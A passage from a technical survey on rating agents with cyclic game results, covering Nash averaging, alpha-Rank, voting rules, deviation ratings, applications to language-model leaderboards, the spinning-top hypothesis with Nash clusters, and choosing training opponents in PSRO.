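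Invariance means that adding copies of an agent doesn't affect the ratings. Suppose the pool contains two identical agents, Zen 1 and Zen 2. A mixture with 10% of one and 15% of the other gets the same results against every opponent as a mixture with 25% of a single Zen. So merging the two Zens in any equilibrium of the larger pool gives an equilibrium of the original pool, and splitting Zen's share of an original equilibrium in any way gives an equilibrium of the larger pool. How we divide that share doesn't affect any agent's score against the mixture. The maximum-entropy rule divides it evenly, which is why each Zen has a weight of 0.125 in the table.

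This argument is complete only if the original table has a single equilibrium. In the example where A and B tie, adding a copy of A makes the most even mixture one third each of A, its copy and B. A and its copy together then have two thirds of the weight, and C's rating drops from −0.3 to −0.37. Agents rated zero stay at zero, so only lower-rated agents are affected, and exact ties are uncommon when every pair has played many games. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) identify this sensitivity of ordinary entropy to copies in games with more than two players in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, and replace ordinary entropy with a measure that counts similar strategies as one.

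Continuity is the weakest of the three. If no entry in the table changes by more than a small amount, the old equilibrium loses by at most that amount on average, but the new equilibrium may be very different. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues show this with a table C + εT, where C is a game of rock-paper-scissors with margins of 1, T contains the differences between ratings of 1, 0 and −1, and ε sets how much skill matters. Up to ε = 1/2, the equilibrium weights are (1 + ε)/3, (1 − 2ε)/3 and (1 + ε)/3. Above 1/2, the first agent has all the weight.

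| | Weight at ε = 0.49 | Rating at ε = 0.49 | Weight at ε = 0.51 | Rating at ε = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 0.497 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |
| **Agent 3** | 0.497 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |

The jump happens because agent 1 goes from narrowly losing to agent 3 to narrowly beating it, which ends the cycle. If the entries are log-odds, agent 1's win rate against agent 3 rises only from 49.5% to 50.5%, and an analyst would need roughly 10,000 games to tell the two rates apart. Agent 2 drops from a tie for first to a clear last, although its own results have hardly changed.

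### Rating agents by their results on tasks

When agents don't play each other, researchers usually compare them by averaging their scores on a set of tasks, such as different video games. Nash averaging instead treats the comparison as a zero-sum game between one player who chooses an agent and wants a high score, and another who chooses a task and wants a low one. An agent's rating is its expected score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks, and a task is difficult if the equilibrium mixture of agents scores poorly on it.

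Suppose a program scores 1 on nine games and 0 on a tenth, while a human scores 0.6 on the nine and 1 on the tenth. The program has the better average, 0.9 against 0.64. In the equilibrium, the tenth game has a weight of 29%, the other nine share the remaining 71%, and both agents score 0.71. The nine games count as one because each agent scores the same on all of them.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues applied this method to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games. The agents included several well-known learning programs, a human, an agent that acted at random and one that did nothing. Each game's scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that the games could be compared. The human tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had appeared better than humans only because the set contained too many games that suit programs and too few that test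 specifically human skills.

This is weaker than it sounds, because a human can tie for first by being far ahead on very few games, as the example with ten games shows. The standard solver used to compute the equilibrium also may not have found the maximum-entropy equilibrium. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, and the human would get no weight in a pool that included such an agent.

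### Objections to Nash averaging

Lanctot and colleagues repeated the analysis with eight learning programs on the same number of Atari games. Rainbow tied for first with three others, even though it beat each of the other seven programs on more games than it lost. If the ratings were based on agent-versus-agent results, an agent that beat every other would get all the weight. Here the equilibrium weights depend on scores on an adversarial mixture of tasks, so an agent can lose its lead because of a single bad task.

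One reply is that a tie is correct when each agent is best at something, and that any strict order would depend on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. This is convincing for rock, paper and scissors, but less so for Rainbow, which a person choosing one agent for a typical Atari game would have good reason to pick.

The ratings also depended on only four of the 54 games: Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. Lanctot and colleagues found the same pattern in AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks. Web shopping had 86.5% of the weight and a household task had the rest. GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo because most of the weight fell on the only task where GPT-4 wasn't first. An agent's rating doesn't change if its score on an unused task rises or falls a little, which wastes data. One could argue that the unused tasks still affect the result, since any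 of them could have been in the equilibrium and each was left out because the equilibrium agents already do well enough on it.

When Lanctot and colleagues added a human and a random agent to the Atari table, the human replaced one of the four leaders. The weight moved to the games Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Montezuma's Revenge, of which only Breakout was in the first set. Rescaling may explain some of this change, because a new highest or lowest score in a game changes how that game's scores are scaled. Without rescaling, all the weight would go to Skiing because its scores are large negative numbers.

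Noise in the results between agents can have similar effects. If Zen had beaten the value version in 49% of games instead of 60%, the value version would have all the weight, and the policy version would drop from joint first to last with a rating of −0.2. Over 20 games, a 60% win rate is less than one standard error from 50%. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues mention a smoother approximation to the equilibrium, in which the players respond to slightly perturbed payoffs, but it is no longer invariant to copies. Resampling the games many times and recalculating the ratings each time shows which ratings are reliable, though it doesn't remove the instability.

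Finally, Nash averaging doesn't let the analyst control how much each task counts. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues accept this as a limitation. Lanctot and colleagues argue that a rating method shouldn't be invariant to copied tasks, since repeating a task is a natural way to make it count for more. Liu and colleagues disagree, because on a public site anyone can submit the same prompt hundreds of times. Both positions are reasonable for the cases they address. A company that knows what its customers need can set the weights itself, while the operator of an open leaderboard can't assume that popular prompts are important.

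### Alternatives

**α-Rank**, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, rates each agent by its weight, which is the share of time that an imagined process spends on that agent in the long run. The process moves from agent to agent, mostly to agents that beat the current one. In the simplest version, it moves at the same rate to any agent that beats the current one and never moves to one that loses to it.

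With this version, the three Go programs each get one third, because each loses to exactly one other. If we add a second copy of Zen, two agents now beat the value version, so the process leaves it twice as quickly. The value version's share falls to 20%, the policy version's rises to 40%, and each Zen gets 20%. So α-Rank can represent cycles, but it isn't invariant to copies.

**Voting** treats each task as a voter who ranks the agents by their scores. The scores don't need rescaling, because the ranking is the same whether they are in points or seconds. Lanctot and colleagues tried nine voting rules on the eight Atari agents, and all nine put Rainbow first. Only A3C changed position relative to the others. Adding the human and the random agent left the relative order of the original eight almost unchanged.

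The Borda count and similar scoring rules are quick to compute, but adding copies of an agent can change the outcome. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method aren't affected by copies, and they always elect the agent that beats every other by a majority, if there is one. Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, which have both properties and also guarantee that if two groups of voters agree on a winner, combining the groups doesn't change it.

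A maximal lottery is a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are majorities of votes, so it is a mixture of agents that no agent beats on average. If each game between two agents counts as a vote and all pairs play equally often, the equilibrium is the same as for win rates minus one half, so the Go programs would again get 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25. In practice, maximal lotteries differ from Nash averaging when agents are rated on tasks, because each task has a fixed vote, whereas Nash averaging has an opposing player who chooses the hardest tasks.

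Voting discards the size of each win, so an agent that is slightly ahead on two tasks and far behind on a third wins two votes to one. But some voting rules predicted results better than Elo in a test on human players of Diplomacy, a negotiation game for seven people. Lanctot and colleagues used about 28,000 games to rank the players and 3,000 to test the rankings. Copeland's rule, which counts how many opponents each player beats by a majority, had the lowest error, but the Borda count did worse than Elo.

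**Deviation ratings** keep invariance to copies in games with any number of players, zero-sum or not. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases them on a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator draws a combination of choices for all the players at once, and no player can do better on average by ignoring the coordinator and always making one fixed choice. A strategy's rating is its player's average gain from always playing it instead of following the coordinator, so it is never above zero.

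There may be many such equilibria, so the algorithm chooses one in which players would lose as much as possible by switching. It minimises the largest gain any player could get by switching, fixes the ratings of the strategies that keep this gain from going lower, and repeats the process with the remaining strategies. Each round is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, and there are at most as many rounds as strategies. The resulting ratings are unique even if several equilibria produce them. Adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change the possible gains, because it only repeats a condition that the equilibrium already had to meet.

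Marris and colleagues describe their method as a generalisation of Nash averaging, but the two can give different ratings when a game has several equilibria. In the earlier example where A and B tie, C's Nash average is −0.3 but its deviation rating is −0.5, because the deviation rating algorithm selects the equilibrium that is worst for C. Adding a copy of A doesn't change C's deviation rating.

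| Method | Effect of copied agents | Effect of copied tasks | Unique result? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average or Elo | Ratings change | Ratings change | Yes, up to a constant for Elo | Very low |
| Nash averaging | None if there is one equilibrium | None if there is one equilibrium | Yes, with the maximum-entropy rule | A linear program, then a search for the most even equilibrium |
| α-Rank | Ratings change | Ratings change | Yes, if the process can reach every agent from every other | One equation per agent in a symmetric two-player game |
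| Voting | None for ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries | Count as extra votes | Ties are possible | From very low (Borda) to impractical for large pools (Kemeny-Young) |
| Deviation ratings | None | None | Yes | Up to one linear program per strategy |

### Equilibrium ratings of language models

Majority votes can form a cycle even when each judge is consistent. If one judge ranks three agents A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Several groups have therefore applied equilibrium ratings to language models.

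Liu and colleagues compared 17 models on 500 prompts from the arena-hard benchmark. In their game, one player chooses a prompt and two others, the king and the rebel, each choose a model to answer it. Both try to get the better answer, but the rebel receives a penalty for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player scores more when the two answers differ more in quality. A model's rating is what the king would gain by switching to it.

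On the original prompts, the equilibrium ranking was much the same as the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places. Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 extra prompts, the model fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. This shows that the equilibrium method resists exact copies. The first-place ranking is poor evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model, because it was also the judge, and they warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

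They also simulated developers trying to maximise each kind of rating. Models optimised for Elo became increasingly specialised in the skills that the prompts tested most often. Models optimised for the equilibrium rating improved across a wider range of skills, because the equilibrium prompts changed as the models did. The simulation represents a model as a list of skill levels, so it illustrates the incentive but can't measure how strongly it affects real companies.

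Marris and colleagues rated models on the 18 tasks of LiveBench, using data from August 2024. Averages and Elo gave nearly identical ratings. Under deviation ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did especially well at generating code, Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising and GPT-4o at the word puzzle Connections.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that the maximal lottery for more recent LMArena data put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, that model did noticeably worse on prompts in some languages. They therefore looked for a mixture that maximises the worst result over different weightings of the languages, which also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, such mixtures did better in the weakest language group and slightly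 worse in the strongest.

Khalaf and colleagues also give an example with the same kind of jump as C + εT. English speakers prefer model 1 to both of the others, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle, and 80% of the group supports each preference. If 49% of voters are English speakers, models 1 and 3 each have a weight of 49.5%. If 51% are, model 1 has all the weight. *Robust AI Evaluation* handles this by planning for a range of voter populations, whereas *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) computes a different equilibrium for each context. In simulations with cyclic preferences, the context-dependent method recovered the correct equilibrium more accurately than Bradley-Terry models fitted to each context.

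When one agent beats all the others, an equilibrium rating uses very little of the data. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play two-player poker, with 20,000 hands per pair. They dealt every sequence of cards twice, swapping the seats the second time, which makes the game symmetric. GPT-5.2 beat every opponent, winning between 57% and 76% of its matches against each. Grok 4 had the third-highest average winnings but a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its average came from big wins in favourable pairings, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, which finished last.

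Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked the models by average winnings. If they had applied Nash averaging to the match results, GPT-5.2 would have received all the weight, and every other model's rating would have been its result against GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 would have tied because each won 42% of its matches against GPT-5.2, even though o3 won about 70% more chips per hand over the whole tournament. The 36 of 45 pairings that didn't include GPT-5.2 wouldn't have affected the ratings. For Werewolf, a social game with eight players in unequal roles, the researchers used Liu and colleagues' method to measure each model's skill at each role separately.

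### Which method to use

An ordinary average is the right choice if the pool resembles the opponents or tasks that an agent will face. For example, the rating of a program that will play on a public server should reflect how often different styles of play occur there, and copies of an agent in the pool then show how common its style is. If the mix is known but the pool doesn't match it, the analyst can weight the average to match the mix.

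Nash averaging suits a training population full of saved near-copies. Khalaf and colleagues prove a form of invariance: adding an agent that does no better than an existing one against any opponent can't change the weights available to the others. This doesn't cover an old saved version that still beats an opponent its successor loses to, and such a version should be able to affect the result. Nash averaging is also useful if future opponents will look for weaknesses, because it measures each agent against a mixture that no agent in the pool beats on average.

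Neither the weights nor the Nash ratings predict who will win a particular game. Multidimensional Elo or the disc model is better for that, as is plain Elo if the cyclic component is small. Voting is a good choice when scores on different tasks have no common unit and each task should count a fixed amount. Deviation ratings are worth the extra computation mainly when there are more than two players, or when prompts and models are both being evaluated. Marris and colleagues ran a small simulation that repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated strategies with new random ones. Both deviation ratings and plain averages brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a game that wasn't zero-sum.

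## Finding where in the range of skill the cycles lie

A cyclic share summarizes a whole table of results in one number, so it doesn't show which agents the cycles run through. Two populations could both be 30% cyclic even if the cycles are among the weakest agents in one and the strongest in the other. The difference matters for training because agents that start above the cycles can improve by plain self-play, while agents that have to climb through them need enough different opponents to avoid cycling through strategies without improving.

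Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that the games people choose to play have few cycles among the worst strategies, many among mediocre ones and few among the best. If height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling, such a game looks like a spinning top.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

The hypothesis starts from what makes a game worth playing. Players need to feel that practice helps, so those who improve should start beating less experienced opponents, which requires a strong order of skill. Players also want a choice of styles. An opening in chess or Go may do well against some openings and badly against others, so two players of about equal skill can have very different records against the same rival. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that this variety shrinks as players improve, until results among the best players depend mostly on skill, which makes the upper part of the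 spinning top a cone.

The lower point exists because a game also contains strategies designed to lose. Losing is usually easier than winning, but very few strategies lose to every other one. Strategies designed neither to win nor to lose lie between the two ends. The researchers proved that games such as Go and StarCraft contain extremely long cycles of these strategies, though a person would hardly ever play them.

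They call games with this shape Games of Skill. The argument about what people enjoy is plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular game has this shape, so they also measured the shape.

### Sorting agents into Nash clusters

The measurement has five steps:

1. Collect agents from the whole range of skill, including some that try to lose.
2. Play every pair against each other and make an antisymmetric table of results.
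3. Find the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium. The agents with positive weight in it are the first Nash cluster.
4. Remove these agents and repeat step 3 with the rest until none are left.
5. Plot the size of each cluster against its rank.

In one population of six agents, a champion beats everyone, a novice loses to everyone, and rock, paper and scissors beat each other in the usual way. The sixth agent, a specialist, beats rock and the novice but loses to the other three. The first equilibrium contains only the champion, which forms the first cluster. Without the champion, the equilibrium is an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, which form the second cluster. The specialist scores (1 − 1 − 1)/3 ≈ −0.33 against that mixture, so it is not in the second cluster. Of the two remaining agents, the specialist beats the novice, so the specialist forms the third cluster and the novice the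 fourth.

| Cluster | Members | Three-way cycles through each member |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Champion | 0 |
| **2** | Rock, paper, scissors | 2, 1, 2 |
| **3** | Specialist | 1 |
| **4** | Novice | 0 |

The cycles can be counted using a table W that has a 1 wherever the row agent beats the column agent and a 0 everywhere else. The entry for agent i on the diagonal of W³ is the sum of W(i, j)W(j, k)W(k, i) over all j and k. Each product is 1 only if i beats j, j beats k and k beats i, so the sum is the number of three-way cycles through i. The same method works for cycles of four or five agents, but for six or more the diagonal also counts walks that go round two smaller loops. No efficient method is known for finding the longest cycle in a large table.

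Cluster size and the number of cycles are different measures. In the example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats the specialist and the specialist beats rock. This cycle, one of the two, spans two clusters, so a plot of cluster sizes alone would not show it.

### Why earlier clusters never lose to later ones

Nash clusters have a consistent order even when individual agents don't. To compare clusters, Czarnecki and colleagues use relative population performance, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2019. For populations A and B, imagine a game in which one player may choose only agents from A and the other only agents from B. Both play their best mixtures, p and q. The relative population performance of A against B is A's expected score,

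v(A, B) = Σ p(i) M(i, j) q(j),

where M(i, j) is the score of agent i from A against agent j from B, and the sum covers all such pairs. If it is positive, A is the better population. For example, rock, paper and scissors as a population score 1 against the specialist, because their side simply never chooses rock. An average over the three would give only 0.33.

An earlier cluster never scores below zero against a later one. When the procedure formed the earlier cluster, the agents in later clusters were still in the pool, and no agent in the pool could beat the equilibrium mixture on average. This mixture contains only agents from the earlier cluster, so the earlier cluster can play it against the later one and score at least zero.

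This order is weaker than a ranking of individuals, as the specialist's win against rock shows, but it still makes cluster rank a usable scale of skill. For the plots, the researchers placed each cluster by its average relative population performance against all the clusters.

### Experiments on nine games

Even Tic-Tac-Toe has about 10^567 strategies that behave differently when each must cover both sides of the game, so Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies for each of eight board games. Most of their agents used alpha-beta search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead, in this case from zero to nine. Some agents searched for ways to lose. Others used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating games, with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations. The researchers used 50 random seeds for each setting, for a total of 2,000 agents. After they removed agents with identical results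 against all opponents, about 1,000 remained in a typical game.

The ninth table, for StarCraft II, came from AlphaStar's final league of about 900 agents. For contrast, the researchers included artificial games and games that theorists invented for study.

| Game | Agents | Cluster size as skill rises |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe, its reverse (a line loses), Connect Four, and small versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor | About 1,000 in a typical game | Rises, then falls |
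| StarCraft II (AlphaStar's league) | About 900 | Rises, then falls |
| Blotto, 10 units on five battlefields | About 1,000 | Keeps rising |
| Elo game, ratings spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 | 1,000 | Always one |
| Disc game, points spread evenly over the disc | 1,000 | No range of skill, a single cluster |

All nine games that people play had the predicted shape. In Go on a three-by-three board, the strongest clusters still contained several agents, which the researchers attribute to the symmetry of the board. Blotto clusters keep growing because the battlefields are interchangeable. A good division of the units is equally good in any order, and a player who favours one order is easy to exploit, so strong play means mixing over all the orders. The results for Kuhn poker were similar to those for Blotto.

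The cluster sizes in the contrast games show that the method doesn't find a spinning top in every game. The fitted curves in the plots add little to this evidence, because they are skewed bell curves, which can't have more than one hump.

### Does the shape come from the game or the sample?

How the researchers chose their agents could explain some of the narrowing. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a search nine moves deep reaches the end of the game, so the seed should no longer matter, and removing duplicates should leave only one of the 50 versions of the deepest ordinary searcher. The seed decides more of a shallow searcher's moves, so its versions stay distinct. The sample would then vary more at middling strength than at the top, whatever the game was like. Perfect players of Tic-Tac-Toe can differ a good deal, since many moves lead to a draw, and the sample captures only part of that variety.

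Czarnecki and colleagues made two checks that don't depend on sampling. For Tic-Tac-Toe, they used their theorem about long cycles to calculate a minimum length for the longest cycle among all players who search to a given depth. This minimum fell rapidly as the depth increased. The method itself contributes to the fall, because it counts no further variety in a position once the search settles the moves, and deeper search settles them sooner. They also designed a three-step game in which players flip a bit or guess its value, with only 161 strategies, so they could include every one. The plot again looked like a spinning top, with Nash clusters of up to 40 strategies. The shape can therefore occur without sampling, although they built this game to have it.

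The small boards are another limit. The search agents played Go on three-by-three and four-by-four boards, where a short search covers much of the game, so they can't represent the range of skill from beginner to master on a full board.

For StarCraft II, the researchers warn that the shape reflects AlphaStar's training and not necessarily the game itself. No AlphaStar agent is trained to lose, so one would expect only the upper cone. The lower point appears because later agents trained to beat the early ones, while the early ones never trained to defend against them and so lose as if trained to. Cycles became common when the developers added exploiters, which are agents trained to find weaknesses in others. The researchers would expect only the cone if weak strategies were sampled more evenly.

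Using maximum-entropy equilibria can also enlarge the clusters, because ties count as variety. Suppose 20 Tic-Tac-Toe players never lose and always draw with one another. Any mixture of them is an equilibrium, and the most even one contains all 20, so they form a cluster of 20 with no cycle in it. Choosing the least even equilibrium each time would give 20 clusters of one. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their choice can make the top of the shape too wide. This bias works against their hypothesis at the strong end, but ties elsewhere could also widen the middle. Counting three-way cycles avoids the problem, because a loop of wins contains no draws.

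A more serious difficulty comes from a model that the researchers offer in support of the hypothesis. They gave each of 1,000 imaginary agents a skill S from a bell curve and set the score of i against j to

S(i) − S(j) + noise(i, j),

with independent random noise for each pair. The table has no rules, openings or styles, yet it has the shape of a spinning top. If the noise is small, every Nash cluster contains agents of similar skill, because an agent whose skill lead over another outweighs the noise does better than the other against every opponent. Cycles therefore form mainly between near-equals, and a bell curve has most near-equals in the middle. An agent of average skill has about seven times as many close neighbours as one two standard deviations above average, and about 55 times as many pairs of neighbours with which it could form a cycle.

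Czarnecki and colleagues treat this as a simple model of a Game of Skill. It also suggests that a hump in the middle may show only where most agents are. When they added noise to Elo games, in which skill is spread evenly, they did not get a spinning top. A fair test of a real game would compare equal numbers of distinct agents at each skill level.

### Chess and Xiangqi players

Games between people avoid the problems of search agents and tiny boards. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, by Ricky Sanjaya, Jun Wang and Yaodong Yang, uses human games partly because chess programs with shallow search play quite differently from weak human players. The games come from Lichess between 2013 and 2020 and from FICS in 2019. The full collection exceeded a billion games, but the researchers sampled only 120,000 a month from Lichess.

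Few pairs of people play each other often enough to fill a table, so the researchers divided players into narrow bands of Elo rating and treated each band as one agent. One band's score against another was its average result, with equal weight on its games as White and its games as Black. If there were no games with one of these colour assignments, they used the score that Elo predicts.

In every year and on both servers, Nash clusters were largest and three-way cycles most common at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700. Most players were also in this range. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang suggest that cycles help to explain why many people get stuck there, since they have to learn to handle many different counter-strategies.

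The table is poorly suited to showing this because each band averages over many people with different styles, and styles that beat each other in a loop largely cancel out. It is hard to see why players rated about 1500 should collectively beat those at 1510, who beat those at 1520, who beat those at 1500. Chance is a simpler explanation for loops between neighbouring bands. Elo predicts that a player will beat somebody rated 10 points lower 51.4% of the time, and it would take almost 5,000 games to distinguish this reliably from 50%.

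Filling the gaps with Elo predictions makes matters worse, because Elo's predictions never form a cycle. Gaps are most likely at the extremes of the rating scale, where there are few players, so the method removes possible cycles where the hypothesis predicts few. The crowding of players around 1300 to 1700 can also be explained without cycles, since most measures of skill have a crowded middle and Lichess gives new players a rating of 1500.

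The same caution applies to *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which used the method on Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. It drew on a little over 10,000 games from the website PlayOK and again found the largest clusters at middling Elo ratings. Fifty rating bands would form 1,225 pairings, with about eight games for each, so much of such a table must come from Elo predictions and luck.

Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three versions, A, B and C, of a program saved during self-play. A beat B 62% of the time, B beat C 54% of the time, and C apparently beat A 63% of the time, although the text gives a different pair for the last result. Each pair played at least 100 games. If B and C played only 100, 54% is less than one standard error from an even result, so the cycle may not be real.

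Bertrand and colleagues found a largely consistent order among strong chess players on Lichess, using games in which one side was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. This fits the claim that there are few cycles near the top of the skill range. But it can't test the claim about the middle, since the data contain no middling players.

### Similar agents form hierarchies

There is another reason why cycles may be rare at the top. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, show that agents which closely resemble one another tend to have a consistent order, even in a game that allows many cycles. They describe each agent by a list of traits and assume that its results change smoothly as the traits change. For agents x and y close to some point, the score is then

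f(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + h(x, y),

where r is a rating that changes in proportion to the traits, and h is a correction that shrinks faster than the rating differences as the agents become more alike.

The disc game shows how this works. Take two agents near the point (1, 0), at (1 + u, v) and (1 + u′, v′). The score of the first against the second is

(1 + u)v′ − v(1 + u′) = (v′ − v) + (uv′ − vu′).

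The first bracket is a difference of ratings, so only the second can produce cycles. If u and v are typically about 0.1, the first bracket is about 0.1 and the second about 0.01, so the table is roughly 1% cyclic. If they are typically about 0.2, it is about 4% cyclic, compared with 100% for the whole disc.

This doesn't happen around the centre of the disc, where the score is just uv′ − vu′ and a population stays cyclic however tightly it is packed. In general, Cebra and Strang's result requires a direction in which a slight change lets an agent beat its own copies. An equilibrium inside the space of traits has no such direction, so cycles can persist there if agents have more than one trait. An equilibrium at the edge of the space can still have one, because the boundary prevents agents from changing any further that way. When it does, similar agents near it form a hierarchy.

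So a set of strong agents may have few cycles because training made them alike, rather than because strong play has few cycles. Cebra and Strang point out that people long thought Go was highly transitive, until researchers found programs that beat superhuman Go programs but lose to amateurs. Their own evidence consists of proofs and simulations of small artificial games, so it doesn't show how much of the narrowing in real games comes from similarity. The smoothness assumption may also fail for programs that always choose the same moves, because a tiny change to such a program can turn a win into a loss.

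### How many agents a training population needs

If a game has the spinning-top shape, the width at each level indicates how many opponents a learner needs at that level. Czarnecki and colleagues first prove this for layered games, in which every agent in a layer beats every agent in all lower layers, so cycles can occur only within a layer. Layer sizes increase up to the widest layer and then decrease. For example, a game whose agents are a champion, the trio of rock, paper and scissors, and a novice has layers of one, three and one.

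The training method, fictitious play with a fixed memory, keeps a population of fixed size. Each new agent must beat every current member before it replaces an old one, so it can't come from a lower layer than the strongest member's. It can come from the same layer only if it isn't already in the population, since an agent can't beat its own copy. Once the population contains the entire layer, any new agent must come from a higher one.

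A population that has climbed past the widest layer needs to be only as large as the layer its strongest member is in, because the layers above are no larger. One that starts below the widest layer may need to be as large as that layer. A population of this size is guaranteed to converge to the best agents, but a smaller one sometimes works too. For example, if the population contains only rock and paper, scissors can't be added because it loses to rock, so the next agent must be the champion. In a monotonic game with no ties, every layer has one agent and plain self-play is enough.

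Real games don't divide so neatly, and for these the researchers prove a weaker result about Nash clusters. If a population contains a complete cluster, any agent that beats every member of the population belongs to an earlier cluster. An agent from the same cluster or a later one would have been in the pool when the procedure formed the complete cluster, so it couldn't beat that cluster's equilibrium mixture on average. But an agent that beats every member of the population also beats every mixture of them, including that one. The result holds even if the developer doesn't know that the population contains a complete cluster.

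The guarantee covers only one step because, as Sanjaya, Wang and Yang note, the next population may not contain a complete cluster. There may also be no agent that beats every member of the population. For example, suppose the lower cluster is three specialists that form a cycle with one another, and each beats a different one of rock, paper and scissors and loses to the other two. Rock, paper and scissors then each lose to one specialist, so a training rule that requires a win against every opponent would get stuck, even though rock, paper and scissors each score 0.33 on average against the specialists.

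Czarnecki and colleagues used a more lenient rule in their experiment, requiring a new agent to beat the population on average. This avoids getting stuck in the example, but the theorem no longer applies. The three Go programs from earlier show why. Their equilibrium weights are 0.625 for the value version, 0.125 for the policy version and 0.25 for Zen. Suppose a fourth program scores −0.15 against the value version, 0.5 against the policy version and −0.05 against Zen. It would pass the test because it beats the three by 0.1 on average, but it scores −0.04 against the equilibrium mixture, so it belongs to a later cluster.

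The experiment used the agents from the nine games and the contrast games. Training began with a population of the weakest agents. At each step, the method replaced the oldest agent in the population with the weakest agent in the sample that beat the population on average. This choice is deliberately pessimistic. It makes up for the many strong agents in the sample and is meant to resemble a learner that makes small improvements.

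Small populations cycled. Larger ones reached higher levels before cycling, and above a critical size, training reached the strongest agents in almost all the games. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling, while in the Elo game a population of one was enough to avoid it. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang repeated the experiment on their chess tables and found that training converged with populations of 50 or more. No Nash cluster in those tables was much larger than 50, though the critical size didn't always match the size of the largest cluster.

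The agents in these experiments are chosen from a fixed list, so the results show how the method behaves on a given table and leave out the difficulty of training a neural network. A developer can't use the critical sizes to work out how many agents a full game requires. Finding the widest layer of a real game would require examining the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could calculate perfect play directly.

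### Why a good starting point reduces the number

Under the hypothesis, random play starts a population below or near the widest part of the spinning top. Agents that first learn to imitate people start higher up, where the layers are narrower, so by the layered-game result they need fewer opponents. Search or a network design that makes sensible play easier to learn can have the same effect. In the Tic-Tac-Toe calculation, limiting agents to good first moves shortened the guaranteed cycles, much as deeper search did.

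Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that the more prior knowledge developers use, the simpler the training population can be. They compare well-known game programs by inferring which part of the top each had to explore. The comparison assumes that the hypothesis is true and that each program came close to the best possible play, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't test it.

Starting a population from imitation of human play has a drawback if strong agents can still lose to unusual, less skilled strategies. The population may never produce those strategies, so its agents would have no training against them. A developer who wants agents to withstand such strategies has to add them to the population deliberately, even if a much smaller population would be enough to keep average skill rising.

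## Choosing which opponents to train against

An agent gets good at beating the opponents it meets in training, so anyone with a population has to decide how often a new agent should meet each existing one. The decision can follow a rule that turns the payoff matrix into a training target. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, divide the training loop around such a rule into three phases:

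1. Complete: play the newest agent against every other agent and add the results to the payoff matrix.
2. Solve: use the matrix to give each agent in the population a weight.
3. Expand: train a new agent to score as highly as possible against opponents drawn with these weights, add it to the population and return to step 1.

Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced this loop in 2017 as policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. The oracle is the training method in step 3, such as reinforcement learning or evolution. Theorists often assume an exact oracle, which always finds the best response. Balduzzi and colleagues require only that the oracle improve on the current agent's score by some minimum amount whenever possible.

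Five rules differ mainly in step 2:

| Rule | Weights | New agents per round |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed opponent** | All on one opponent, which never changes | One |
| **Latest copy** | All on the newest agent | One |
| **Uniform** | Equal for every agent so far | One |
| **Nash** | A Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix | One |
| **Rectified Nash** | Nash weights, but each learner meets only the agents it beats or ties | One for each agent in the equilibrium |

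### A single opponent

In an additive game, it is enough to train against one fixed opponent, because any change that raises the learner's score against that opponent raises it equally against all others.

In a monotonic game, a fixed opponent soon becomes too easy. Under Elo's model, an agent rated 800 points above its opponent wins 99% of games, and a small rise in its rating adds only 4% as much to its chance of winning as it would against an equal opponent. Training against a fixed opponent can also favor a weaker agent over a stronger one. Of the three players described earlier, the first beats both of the others 60% of the time and the second beats the third 90% of the time, so the best response to the third player is the second, although the first is the strongest. In a cyclic game, an agent trained against one opponent learns a counter to it but loses to whatever beats that counter.

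Training against the latest copy, or plain self-play, solves both problems in a monotonic game. If training starts from the third player, an exact oracle finds the second player and then the first. In a cyclic game, self-play goes round the cycle. Neither rule needs a payoff matrix, so every game played can be used for training.

### The average of past versions

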